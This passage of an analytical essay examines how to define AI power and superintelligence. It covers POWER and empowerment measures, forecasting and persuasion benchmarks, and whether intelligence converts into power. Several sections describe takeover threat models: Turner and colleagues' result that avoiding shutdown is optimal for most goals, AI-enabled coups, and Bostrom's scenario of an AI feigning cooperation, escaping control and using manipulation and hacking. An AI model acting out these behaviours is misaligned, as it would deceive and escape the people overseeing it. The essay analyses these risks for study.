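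A revised version drops that assumption. An AI becomes takeover-capable when plausible interventions in human-controlled institutions over the next few months would no longer be enough to prevent a plausible takeover. An AI running out of control inside the company that built it is not yet takeover-capable if outsiders could still defeat it by forcing the company to improve its security. The critic asked what intervention could stop a country like China from building powerful AI in the long run, since it could move its factories and data centres underground. The reply was that a delay counts as prevention. Two people who agree about an AI's abilities could still disagree about whether it is takeover-capable if they expect different responses from governments.

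The critic suggested judging a model by how much its theft would increase the risk of an AI-assisted takeover, with a doubling as a possible threshold. A model whose theft raised the risk from 5% to 10% would then qualify, but one whose theft raised it from 40% to 60% would not, even though the second increase is four times as large in percentage points. Under this rule, a model is less likely to qualify when the risk is already high.

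Another proposed milestone is self-sufficiency, which can be assessed without predicting how humans would respond. An AI population is self-sufficient if it could keep copying itself indefinitely after every human suddenly died. It would need robots, power stations and chip factories as well as good software. Engineers could check much of this by tracing what the machines depend on. But self-sufficiency is a poor guide to power over people. An AI might control a government while relying on human electricians, and a self-sufficient AI population might lose a war.

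### Transformative AI

In 2016, Holden Karnofsky of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy defined "transformative AI" as AI that sets off a change at least on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution. The reference page *Transformative AI* notes that the term refers to an AI's effects rather than to what it can do, as AGI and superintelligence do. This suits a funder preparing for such a change, whether it comes from one highly capable system or from thousands of mediocre ones.

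Muehlhauser reports in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"* that most people who encounter the definition misunderstand it. He attributes this partly to popular talk of a similar-sounding "fourth industrial revolution". Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019) write in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* that it is far from obvious what would make a change comparable to the industrial revolution. Some people who use the term also add conditions to the definition. The *ETAI White Paper* (2024), written to encourage research on the economics of transformative AI, attributes to Karnofsky a definition that requires the transition to be much faster than earlier ones. An AI that remade the economy over 150 years would satisfy the original wording but not this one.

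An effect may also take a long time to appear. Narayanan and Kapoor recall that for nearly forty years after Edison opened his first central power station, electric dynamos had little visible effect on productivity statistics. The gains came after factory owners redesigned their buildings around production lines. Someone who judged electricity by its effects after twenty years would have concluded that it was not transformative, and examining the dynamos would not have corrected that mistake.

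Carlsmith has a different reason for not using the term as his threshold. An AI that disempowered humanity would be transformative, but the transformation is what he wants to forecast, so he needs a description of the AI that is available beforehand. Good kept the intelligence explosion out of his definition for the same reason. Karnofsky's fuller definition partly provides such a description. It lists several conditions, any of which is enough, and one is that the AI could do everything human scientists do in developing certain new technologies. Someone could in principle test for that ability before the technology had changed anything.

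### POWER: how good a position is for many goals

Money is useful for almost any goal, and being locked in a cell is an obstacle to almost any goal. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turn this observation into a measure, which they write in capitals as POWER. They describe the world as a set of states. The agent moves between states by choosing actions, and a goal is a list that gives each state a reward. The POWER of a state s is

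POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × average over goals R of [V*(R, s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V*(R, s, γ) is the total reward that the best policy would earn for goal R, starting from s. The discount rate γ lies between 0 and 1, and a higher value gives more weight to later rewards. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for the present state, because the agent has no control over that state. The factor (1 − γ)/γ converts the total into a weighted average reward per step. Without it, the result would grow without limit as γ approached 1.

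Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. An agent locked in a cell forever gets the reward of that one state, which averages 0.5. An agent that can choose between two states and stay in the one it prefers gets the higher of two random numbers, which averages 2/3. With three states to choose from, the average is 3/4.

With k lasting options, the best reward averages k/(k + 1). Each reward is below x with probability x, so all k are below x with probability xᵏ, and the best one exceeds x with probability 1 − xᵏ. Integrating this from x = 0 to x = 1 gives 1 − 1/(k + 1), or k/(k + 1).

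Options must last to count fully toward POWER. Suppose a very patient agent can either stay where it is or visit one other place, from which it must return immediately. If it prefers the other place, it can spend only half its time there. Its POWER is 7/12, or about 0.58, which is higher than the cell's 0.5 but lower than the 0.67 of an agent free to stay in either place.

These numbers depend on which goals go into the average. If the only goal is to be in the cell, the cell has the highest POWER of any state. Turner and colleagues address this by shuffling the rewards among the states in every possible way and counting how many shuffles favour each position. If one position offers a copy of everything another offers, plus something more, at least as many shuffles favour it as favour the other. This only partly solves the problem, because it counts all shuffles equally, and people who design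 an AI do not choose its goals at random. Legg and Hutter's measure has a similar problem with the weights it gives to environments.

Turner and colleagues developed the measure to study whether agents would seek power. They prove that in many environments where someone can shut the agent down, avoiding shutdown is the best policy for most goals, because shutdown leaves the agent with only one option. In Pac-Man, for instance, staying alive is best under most possible reward functions, even though most of them are unrelated to the game's usual score. They caution that the theorems cover the best possible policies in simple, fully visible worlds, and do not prove that a superintelligent AI would seek power.

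The best policy also doesn't always move toward the position with the most POWER. In one example, the agent can go to a position with a POWER of 3/4 or to one with a POWER of 2/3, and going to the lower-POWER position is optimal for two-thirds of goals. Having more options is valuable on average, but for most goals the detour to get them isn't worthwhile.

### Empowerment: how many outcomes an agent can select

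An older measure, empowerment, does not depend on goals. It is the maximum amount of information that an agent's actions can carry about what the agent will observe a set number of steps later. Engineers call this maximum channel capacity. An agent has high empowerment if its choices lead to many distinguishable outcomes, much as a telegraph line has high capacity if the receiver can tell many messages apart.

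When each action always has the same effect, an agent's empowerment in bits is the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinct states it can bring about. An agent that can bring about any one of eight states has log₂ 8 = 3 bits, because three yes-or-no choices are enough to pick out one of eight. Ten buttons that all open the same door give 0 bits. Unreliable actions give less empowerment. A lever that moves a machine left or right gives 1 bit if it always works, about 0.53 bits if the machine goes the wrong way 10% of the time, and 0 bits if it goes the wrong way half the time.

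The two measures behave differently as options multiply.

| Lasting options, reachable in one step | POWER with random rewards | Empowerment over one step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0 bits |
| 3 | 0.75 | 1.58 bits |
| 8 | 0.89 | 3 bits |
| 16 | 0.94 | 4 bits |
| 1,000 | 0.999 | 9.97 bits |

POWER levels off because the best of eight random places is usually good, so eight more add little. Empowerment rises by one bit each time the number of options doubles, whether or not anyone would care about the difference. A viewer with 256 television channels has 8 bits of empowerment, and a president deciding whether to launch a nuclear attack has 1. Both results depend on how someone divides the world into states. If the list of states distinguished each person who would survive or die, the president's choice would affect far more of the world, but it would still be only 1 bit.

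Turner and colleagues criticise empowerment for requiring an arbitrary choice of how many steps to look ahead. In some environments, empowerment keeps switching between two values as that number increases. It can also miss a difference in control. Suppose two travellers each have two possible stopovers and two possible destinations. The first can combine any stopover with any destination, while each of the second's stopovers leads to a different destination. Both have 1 bit of empowerment over the stopover and 1 bit over the destination, yet the first can choose among four journeys and the second between only two. Measuring whole journeys would capture the difference, giving the first traveller 2 bits and the second 1.

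### The best policy and the actual one

POWER and the Legg–Hutter measure separate policy from situation in opposite ways. The earlier example of the ruler and the clerk shows how, if we score each person on the share of their aims they would achieve in each position.

| | In the ruler's office | At the clerk's desk | Average across positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ruler | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| The clerk | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
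| Better of the two | 0.9 | 0.3 | |

Legg and Hutter test every policy in the same situations and average the results, as in the right-hand column. POWER compares positions by how well the best policy would do in each, as in the bottom row, except that it takes the best of all possible policies, not just these two, and averages over many goals. The 0.8 that the actual ruler achieves in his actual office appears in neither the right-hand column nor the bottom row.

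Assuming the best policy can imply, oddly, that everyone with a few dollars has the power to win the lottery, because some ticket would win the jackpot and the best policy is to buy it. Turner and colleagues therefore offer a second version of POWER, which assumes the best policy the agent knows.

Their example is like a building with two rooms. The left room has two ordinary doors, each leading to a different place where the agent can stay. The right room has one ordinary door and two vaults, and each vault opens with only one of an astronomical number of possible codes. By the standard measure, the right room is better because it has three options, which give it a POWER of 0.75, compared with 0.67 for the left. But an agent without the codes can use only the ordinary door in the right room, which reduces that room's value to 0.5 and makes the left room better.

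Learning increases this second kind of power even when the building stays the same. An agent that starts at the entrance and wanders at random scores 0.5. Once it learns the way to the three places behind ordinary doors, it scores 0.75, and with the codes it scores 0.83. This measure comes much closer to the power of a real agent than either the standard version of POWER or the Legg–Hutter score, because it depends on both the agent's policy and its position.

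Using the POWER measure outside a toy example would require a full account of how the world responds to each action. In Turner and colleagues' theory, that response follows fixed rules, whereas people may change the locks after seeing an agent try the door. The theory does not separately model opponents who learn and plan, and Turner and colleagues say that they do not yet formally understand when an agent that seeks POWER would disempower others.

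### Rivals, defences and permissions

How much power an AI gives its users depends partly on what their opponents have. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* describes how a small group with exclusive access to advanced AI could use it to plan political strategy, produce propaganda and find weak points in constitutional safeguards. The group might not need most of the army, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. If the government and the courts had the same AI, they could use it to find and close the same weak points. The AI would be just as capable, but it would give the plotters a much smaller advantage.

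Defences also change over time. Carlsmith expects a world with powerful AI agents to be much better than the world of 2021 at detecting and restraining them, partly because people will have other AI systems to help. Suppose a model can break into any computer whose software is more than a year out of date. It could cause chaos in a country where hospitals and banks rarely update their systems, but could do little in one where they update every month. If the first country updated everything, the model would lose most of its power there, even though the model itself had not changed.

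Permissions also affect an AI's power, even without any hostility. The agent that runs Andon Labs' shop needed a human notary to complete its lease. If a legislature let software sign contracts, the same model would gain the power to rent premises by itself.

Testing a model by itself therefore can't establish whether it is superintelligent in the sense of power. Testers can measure how well it hacks, plans or persuades, but they also need to know who would oppose it, what access it would have and how quickly people would react. They could reach a definite verdict by specifying a place, a date and a list of permissions, much as Genewein and colleagues specify 2010 technology for their human experts. Even then, nobody could safely check the verdict by letting the model act against real opposition, and a simulation would depend on guesses about how governments and rival AIs behave. A model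 might also become superintelligent in this sense without warning, because a war had weakened the institutions that would have stopped it.

Defenders of power-based definitions accept much of this criticism. The writer who proposed "strategically superhuman" agrees that the term is as vague as "AGI", but thinks it comes closer to what makes AI dangerous. Flooding is a useful analogy. Engineers can measure a river's height precisely, but whether a town beside it floods also depends on the height of the town's walls. Residents therefore cannot decide whether to leave from the river's height alone. If they compare the two heights, they can also see that higher walls would reduce the danger, which they would overlook if they thought only about the river.

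The reply is convincing for estimating risk at a given time. It is less helpful to a developer deciding whether to start training a model that will be finished a year later, when the defences may have changed. The developer would have to forecast both the model's abilities and the defences, but could control only the abilities.

Some people who worry about AI takeover avoid the problem by defining superintelligence as an enormous lead in ability. Malo Bourgon heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants a treaty to halt the development of superintelligence. In Clearer Thinking's *Could an international agreement protect us from dangerous AI?* (2026), he describes a system better at every cognitive task than any human, and probably than all humans combined. He compares the gap to that between a person and a mouse or an ant. He argues separately that such a system would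 probably give whoever controlled it a decisive advantage over everyone else. If the lead were that large, the details of human defences might make little difference, but they could decide the outcome if the AI were only somewhat better than people at strategy.

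## How far AI can exceed human performance: forecasting, persuasion and mathematics

AI can gain the enormous lead over humans that Bourgon describes only on tasks where the best possible performance is far above the best human performance. Narayanan and Kapoor think this gap, called *headroom*, is small in most real-world tasks.

"AI as Normal Technology," a Knight First Amendment Institute essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, treats AI's large lead over people in chess as an exception, because chess rewards long, fast calculation. The essay argues that in many other fields, chance decides so much that even the best possible performer would often be wrong, and skilled people already do nearly as well as that performer would.

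Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict in "AI as Normal Technology" that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly when the people work in teams and have simple automated tools. They predict the same for persuading people to act against their own self-interest. They make some allowance for minor human weaknesses, such as limited patience in persuasion, but aren't sure how large it should be.

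### Irreducible error

Forecasters usually measure accuracy with the Brier score. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) defines it as the average of (o − p)², where p is the probability the forecaster gave and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

Suppose an event has a 0.7 chance of happening, given all the available evidence. A forecaster who says p can expect a score of

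0.7 × (1 − p)² + 0.3 × p² = 0.21 + (p − 0.7)²

Suppose an event has a 70% chance, given the available evidence. A perfect forecaster says 0.7 and has an expected Brier score of 0.21, where lower is better. This is the irreducible error, because nobody can do better on the same evidence. A forecaster who says 0.65 has an expected score of 0.2125, and one who says 0.5 has 0.25. Even an AI with unlimited intelligence could therefore improve the score of the forecaster who says 0.65 by only 0.0025, or about 1%.

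A lead that small is also hard to detect. On each question of this kind, the perfect forecaster beats the other by 0.0325 if the event happens and loses by 0.0675 if it doesn't, so chance affects the result of a single question much more than skill does. A lead of 0.0025 would reach twice its standard error only after about 1,300 separate questions.

Better information can change the 0.7. Suppose a local poll would move the chance to either 0.9 or 0.5, with equal probability. Someone who has read the poll expects a score of 0.09 in the first case and 0.25 in the second, which averages 0.17. That is 0.04 better than the forecaster who was perfect without the poll, a lead sixteen times as large as the earlier one.

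The writer Scott Alexander argued that human evolution never selected for good Brier scores, a measure of forecasting accuracy, so there was no reason to think people had reached the limit of forecasting skill. Narayanan and Kapoor reply in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that they were never talking about biological limits, and that irreducible error falls as polling and other data improve. They claim that forecasting needs little computation, so trained teams with simple tools can extract almost all the information in the data.

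The poll could give an AI a lead in two ways. If only the AI's owner has bought it, the lead comes from access to the poll, and a human team with the same access would catch up. If the poll is public but appears among thousands of local news stories that no human team has time to read, the lead comes from how much the AI can process. Narayanan and Kapoor think this kind of advantage matters in chess but not in forecasting.

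### Forecasting in 2026

AI forecasters are usually compared with superforecasters, people with some of the best records in forecasting tournaments. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* describes a 2015 study in which Barbara Mellers and colleagues found that superforecasters could judge events 300 days away as reliably as ordinary forecasters could judge events 60 days away. Beating ordinary people at forecasting is therefore weak evidence of how far AI can exceed human performance.

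ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters. Its "dataset" questions come from records such as share prices, and its "market" questions come from prediction markets and similar platforms. Epoch AI points out that a model can't have memorised the answers, because nobody knows them yet.

Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* found that superforecasters led the best AI models by 0.017 Brier points. The best model score had improved by 0.015 points in a year, so the institute projected that AI would draw level around November 2026. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* reported that in April 2026 superforecasters still led the nearest AI on market questions by 80.3 to 75.8, on a scale where 100 is perfect and 50 is an uninformed guess. By July, Forecasting Research Institute's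 *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically level with superforecasters overall. Cassi's system was the first AI to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions.

The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it has to compare people and AI systems on different questions and adjust for difficulty. It says the results fit parity better than an AI lead. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that the superforecasters of 2024 worked largely alone and seldom updated their forecasts, whereas randomised trials have found that teams do better. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the dispute because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but its objection that they worked alone matters because Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction is mainly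 about teams.

Good Judgment also suspects that some AI systems copy the market. ForecastBench gives its entrants the current market price, and forecasts by one older model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that 442 of the 527 forecasters tested by August did worse than they would have done by repeating the price. None clearly beat the price after correcting for the number of comparisons, though Cassi's system and the superforecasters came close. Either the market price is already near the limit of forecasting accuracy, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect, or there were too few questions to reveal a small lead.

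Other evidence suggests that prices leave some room for improvement. Good Judgment says its superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on US interest-rate decisions. Before the September 2025 cut, they gave it a 100% chance while the market stayed in the low 90s. According to the Hindustan Times article, a developer at the forecasting startup Preseen turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. But this was the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history, and the most successful of many gamblers will look skilled even if most of them were guessing.

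Tournaments on the forecasting platform Metaculus use current human forecasters and hide their predictions from the AI systems, or bots. In spring 2026, ten professional forecasters faced the ten best of 173 bots on 99 questions. Metaculus combined each group's forecasts, usually by taking the median, and scored the two combined forecasts against each other. A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better. The table also includes the summer result from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December.

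| Tournament | Bot team's score against the professionals | Statistically significant human win? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The spring result had a 95% confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37, so either side could have been slightly better. The best individual forecasters were still human, as nine of the ten professionals beat every bot in spring and four did in summer. An AI won the Metaculus Cup, a separate contest open to the public, for the first time in September 2026, and other AIs came second and fifth. The winning AI's developer had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. However, the human entrants were not necessarily the world's best, and the contest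 covered only four months.

Narayanan and Kapoor's first prediction has therefore held so far, but until 2026 the bots were too weak to test it. Both sides can explain why AI has caught up with people, but they disagree about what comes next. If skilled people are already near the limit, the bots' score should level off around zero. If they aren't, it should keep rising. The difference between the spring and summer scores is too small to show which is happening. The tournaments also mix geopolitics with questions about topics like Tesla's deliveries, so they test the prediction only roughly.

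AI forecasts are already much faster and cheaper than human ones. A forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while the startup FutureSearch produces one in ten minutes for a few dollars. In Bostrom's terms, this advantage is closer to speed superintelligence than to quality superintelligence. It could still matter a great deal to an organisation that used to buy one forecast a month and can now buy thousands.

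Less is known about harder kinds of forecast. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* describes a test from about a year earlier in which AI systems did much worse on conditional questions, such as how a particular election result would affect the chance of a stock-market crash. Experts at the Forecasting Research Institute thought AI was still behind the top superforecasters on these questions. Forecasts over many years are harder to test because researchers have to wait for the answers. Both people and AI systems have done badly at forecasting AI. In the summer of 2026, the best human and AI forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of mathematics' Millennium Prize problems that year, and it solved one in September.

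### Persuasion and self-interest

AI's lead in persuasion is much clearer. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), a study in *Science* led by Kobi Hackenburg, found that telling an AI to fill its side of the conversation with information was an effective way to make it persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) then compared AI systems using this method with increasingly skilled people.

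Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid research time and could win up to £1,000. The table shows how far each group moved people's ratings, compared with a chat about an unrelated topic.

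| Human persuaders | Shift in agreement (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

During about eight hours of coaching, debaters could practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. They then made about 54% more checkable claims, but the improvement in their persuasiveness was too small to distinguish from chance. No individual human persuader had a higher estimated effect than the AI.

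The AI wrote 294 words per message and replied in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human message lengths and reply speeds, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of checkable claims in a conversation also accounted for much of how persuasive each group was, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones.

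These results partly support Narayanan and Kapoor's view. At human speed, the best debaters were as persuasive as the AI, which suggests that there was little room to be more persuasive than they were in fifty words. But Narayanan and Kapoor also say that limits on human speed are irrelevant in most areas, and the results count against this claim because speed made a large difference in text conversations.

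Their prediction also requires the person to be acting against their own self-interest. Moving a slider on a survey involves no sacrifice, and they had already said that such tests don't count. They made a similar point about an earlier experiment in which people could give a £20 bonus to charity, since people often donate willingly. The newer experiments vary in how much people were asked to give up.

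| Experiment | What it cost the person | Compared AI with human persuaders? |
|---|---|---|
| Policy opinions | Nothing | Yes |
| Donations to Save the Children | Up to £1 of a study bonus | Yes |
| Petitions | A name and email address | No |
| Sponsored books | $1 in cash, in exchange for a book | No |

In the donation experiment, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues compared Claude Opus 4.6 with canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the same charity for seven years. The AI increased the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers by 7 pence. AI's lead in persuasion therefore extends to decisions about small amounts of real money, but the result does not show that AI can persuade people to act against their interests, since giving an extra 21 pence to help children costs donors little.

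In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) found that a conversation with an AI raised the share of people who signed a real petition by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. The effect was concentrated among people who already supported the cause, which supports the distinction between getting people to act and getting them to act against their interests. The versions of the AI that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures, so the results on policy opinions are a poor guide to what AI can get people to do.

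*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) comes a little closer to testing whether AI can persuade people to act against their own interest. After shopping for a book, in some cases with an AI that promoted sponsored titles, people could keep the book they had chosen or take $1 instead. Between 30.3% and 38.7% of each group kept the book, and the differences between groups were not statistically significant, so the AI didn't measurably increase the number of people who gave up the dollar. But a person who would rather have a book than a dollar isn't acting against their own interest, so the experiment doesn't settle the question.

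Much of the effect on opinions also fades. When Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect among those who replied had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. Changing a person's behaviour for years would probably require repeated access to them, which for an AI depends on its situation as well as its skill.

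### Why mathematics has more headroom

In June 2026, top mathematicians still outperformed AI in mathematics, according to *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026). The best AI system solved six of the ten problems in First Proof, a set that no AI had seen before. By the autumn, AI was solving problems that top mathematicians had failed to solve.

Genewein and colleagues list several of these results. The best known is the proof that the Navier–Stokes equations can produce infinite speeds when a force acts on the fluid. Another is a computer-checked proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns how much faster quantum computers can be than ordinary ones. OpenAI also released hundreds of mathematical manuscripts at once. Zvi Mowshowitz (October 2026), in *New Math from OpenAI*, reports that the company gave its model about 4,000 problems,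 mostly with a single prompt each, and that the model made progress on 372 of them, or about 9%.

A 9% success rate, which would be terrible in a weather forecaster, is impressive here because a mathematician or a proof-checking program can examine each attempt and discard the bad ones. If an AI has a 1% chance of finding a proof each time it tries, and the attempts are independent, it has a 99.3% chance of finding at least one in 500 attempts. In practice the attempts are not fully independent, since a model that lacks a crucial idea may fail every time, but making many attempts still helps.

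Forecasters can't use this method. An AI can make 500 forecasts of an election, but nobody can tell which is best until the votes are counted. Averaging them may remove some random mistakes, but if the available evidence gives a candidate a 0.7 chance of winning, the average still can't be expected to score better than 0.21.

Mathematics also has no hidden information. A mathematician who gives a conjecture a 70% chance of being true is uncertain because they haven't worked it out. If a proof exists, it follows from axioms everyone already has, so more thinking alone could raise the 70% to 100%. By contrast, no amount of thinking will reveal how an undecided voter will vote. Checkable answers also help AI companies train models, because a program can mark millions of attempts without waiting for events or paying experts.

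These results are consistent with Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that AI would far surpass people in relatively few real-world tasks. Mathematics may be one of them, for much the same reason as chess. If so, their claim depends on how much other work resembles mathematics. Genewein and colleagues also mention AI systems that found and confirmed nearly a thousand security flaws in Linux and drafted repairs for them, and one that helped translate half a million lines of code into another programming language in under two weeks. Programs can check much of this work, and most of the necessary information is in the code.

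Even in software, someone has to decide what the program should do, and that may depend on customers who don't yet know what they want. AI can therefore have a lot of room to exceed human performance in one part of a job and little in another. A government that uses AI to design a vaccine, likewise, still has to persuade people to take it.

### Do people still add anything?

Narayanan and Kapoor expect people working with AI to keep up with AI alone. Evidence from forecasting partly supports them. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes an AI system that did slightly worse than the market consensus on 1,610 questions from a prediction market. Combining its forecasts with the consensus gave better results than either alone.

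A weaker forecaster can improve a stronger one's forecasts if they make different mistakes. Suppose the true chance is 0.7, the market's forecast is 0.8 and the AI's is 0.55. Their avoidable errors, measured as squared distance from the true chance, are 0.01 and 0.0225, but the average of their forecasts is 0.675, with an avoidable error of only about 0.0006. If the AI's forecast had instead been 0.85, both would have been too high, and the average would have been less accurate than the market's forecast alone.

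Adding more forecasters does not always improve a forecast. In the summer Metaculus tournament, the ten best bots scored −0.26 against the professionals, but a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08. People could also make an AI's forecasts worse if they were much less accurate than the AI and their predictions had a large weight in the combined forecast.

The AIA result combined a machine's forecast with a market price after the fact, so it also didn't test people working with an AI. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the startup Mantic, says in the Hindustan Times article that he treats the company's AI as another professional who helps him improve his predictions. He thinks human judgement still has an edge over periods of years. A proper trial of this kind of collaboration would give the same questions to people alone, to an AI alone and to people working with that AI. If the AI alone did as well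 as the people working with it, it would have passed the "human obsolescence" test for forecasting.

People may not be able to learn to do everything AI can. The debaters were coached in the AI's methods but still couldn't match it, because they couldn't type or recall facts as fast.

### Limits on any system

Performance has a limit even on tasks where people are far from reaching it. Genewein and colleagues write that a superintelligence would be neither all-knowing nor all-powerful, and list several kinds of constraint.

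Some limits come from basic physics. No signal can travel faster than light, so a message from London to Sydney takes at least about 57 milliseconds. Erasing information uses a minimum amount of energy, known as the Landauer limit. Physics also limits how fast matter can compute and how much information a given space can hold. These limits matter for very large computers, but they are much too loose to keep AI near the human level.

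Time is a tighter constraint. A drug trial that measures five-year survival takes at least five years, however clever its designer is. A superintelligence might choose better drugs to test or simulate part of the trial, but it can't simulate what nobody understands well enough. Building things also takes time, energy and materials.

Ignorance limits prediction in particular, because no instrument measures the present perfectly and small errors grow quickly in some systems. Suppose the error in a forecast doubles every day. Measuring the starting conditions a thousand times more precisely would then give only ten more days of useful forecasts, because ten doublings multiply an error by about a thousand. Weather forecasts become useless after about 15 days for a similar reason. Genewein and colleagues agree with Narayanan and Kapoor that this irreducible error exists, but they disagree about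 how often people are already close to the limit it sets.

Computation has similar limits. For some problems, the best known methods take twice as long each time the problem grows by one item. A computer a million times faster could handle only about 20 more items in the same time. But such limits often apply only to the worst cases, and a good approximate answer may be easy to find. Mathematics also has logical limits, since some true statements can't be proved from a given set of axioms.

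Genewein and colleagues admit that we can't tell from these limits whether a superintelligence could cure ageing or restore the climate. They rule out perfection, but rarely show how much better than people a machine could be at a particular task.

### Results that would settle the dispute

A fair test of the persuasion prediction would need participants with something to lose and human persuaders skilled at taking it from them. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) describes a small version of this test, comparing people with OpenAI's o3. Persuaders earned $1 if the other person chose the persuader's preferred option, while the other person earned $1 for choosing the option that was best for them. A stronger test would use larger sums and experienced salespeople or negotiators. Researchers can't let participants suffer serious losses, but they could return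 the money afterwards.

The Forecasting Research Institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. Good Judgment wants a contest in which people can update their forecasts and real decision-makers choose the questions. A test of Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction would need geopolitical questions and people working in teams with simple tools. Those tools couldn't include the competing AI, because a team could then submit the AI's answers as its own.

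Both sides would also have to agree beforehand on what counts as a meaningful lead. One possibility is 0.02 Brier points, slightly more than the lead superforecasters had before AI caught up. About 170 questions like the 0.7 example would be enough for a lead of that size to reach twice its standard error. If AI won by that much in several rounds, the prediction would be wrong. If AI only matched the best teams' forecasts while the same models kept improving at mathematics, that would be good evidence that Narayanan and Kapoor are right about irreducible error.

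## Whether better thinking brings power

An AI that far outperforms people at mathematics or persuasion has power only once that advantage brings it money, allies or control over events. People who agree about how capable AI will become disagree about how readily this step, called *conversion*, would happen. Some expect an AI that thinks much better than people to find a way to get whatever it lacks. Others think that power depends mostly on what other people allow, and that cleverness is a poor way to get their permission.

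### The case for conversion

In MIRI's *The Power of Intelligence*, written in 2007, Yudkowsky imagines someone watching the animals of five million years ago. Predators had claws and teeth, prey had shells, horns and venom, and no species was winning. Human ancestors lacked all of these features. Their fingers were too weak to cut stone and too large to handle DNA, and their bodies could not get hot enough to melt metal. The observer would have dismissed them, yet their descendants did all three by using one tool to make the next. Yudkowsky thinks people make the same mistake when they assume that an AI on the internet can do nothing interesting without a robot body.

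He also rejects the idea that intelligence means book learning, and counts whatever a brain does to persuade, trade or lead as part of intelligence. He criticises people who say that success takes more than intelligence, "as if charisma resided in the kidneys". To those who ask where an AI would get money, he answers that humans once had no money either and had to invent it.

This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks a machine can't have charm. But it strengthens the link between intelligence and power by widening the definition of intelligence. A model's scores in mathematics and programming cover only part of what Yudkowsky means by the word, so widening the definition means we can infer less from them.

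*Superintelligence 8*, another post for the online reading group on Bostrom's 2014 book, lists six abilities he calls "cognitive superpowers" that would help an AI take control of the world.

| Superpower | What the AI could use it for |
|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Making itself more intelligent |
| Strategizing | Reaching distant goals and overcoming opposition |
| Social manipulation | Winning support and escaping human control |
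| Hacking | Stealing computers, money and infrastructure |
| Technology research | Building weapons and surveillance systems |
| Economic productivity | Earning money to pay for the rest |

An ability counts as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of global civilisation. An AI that hacked better than any person would not qualify if the world's security teams could together match it. But an AI with one superpower might be able to gain others. For example, an AI that was extremely good at AI research could give itself the social skills it lacked.

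Bostrom's takeover scenario follows this route. Researchers build an AI that helps improve itself, and it gradually becomes the main source of its own improvement, gaining the superpowers it lacked. It then prepares in secret, behaving cooperatively and escaping human control if necessary, and finally acts openly. By then it has a *decisive strategic advantage*, meaning technological and other advantages great enough for complete world domination.

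In the discussion under Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), one estimate of the necessary advantage was that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the rest of the world. The AI researcher Paul Christiano pointed out that even then the team would produce about $10 trillion a year, a modest share of the roughly $80 trillion the world produced.

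Another participant objected that the team wouldn't have to outproduce everyone, because it could steal, or dominate only a small, decisive part of the economy such as the armed forces. Christiano thought AI looked better suited to production than to war. He expected that a firm made economically dominant by its AI would be more likely to have its assets seized by force than to succeed in seizing other people's. He made an exception for a sudden jump in capability that caught the world unprepared.

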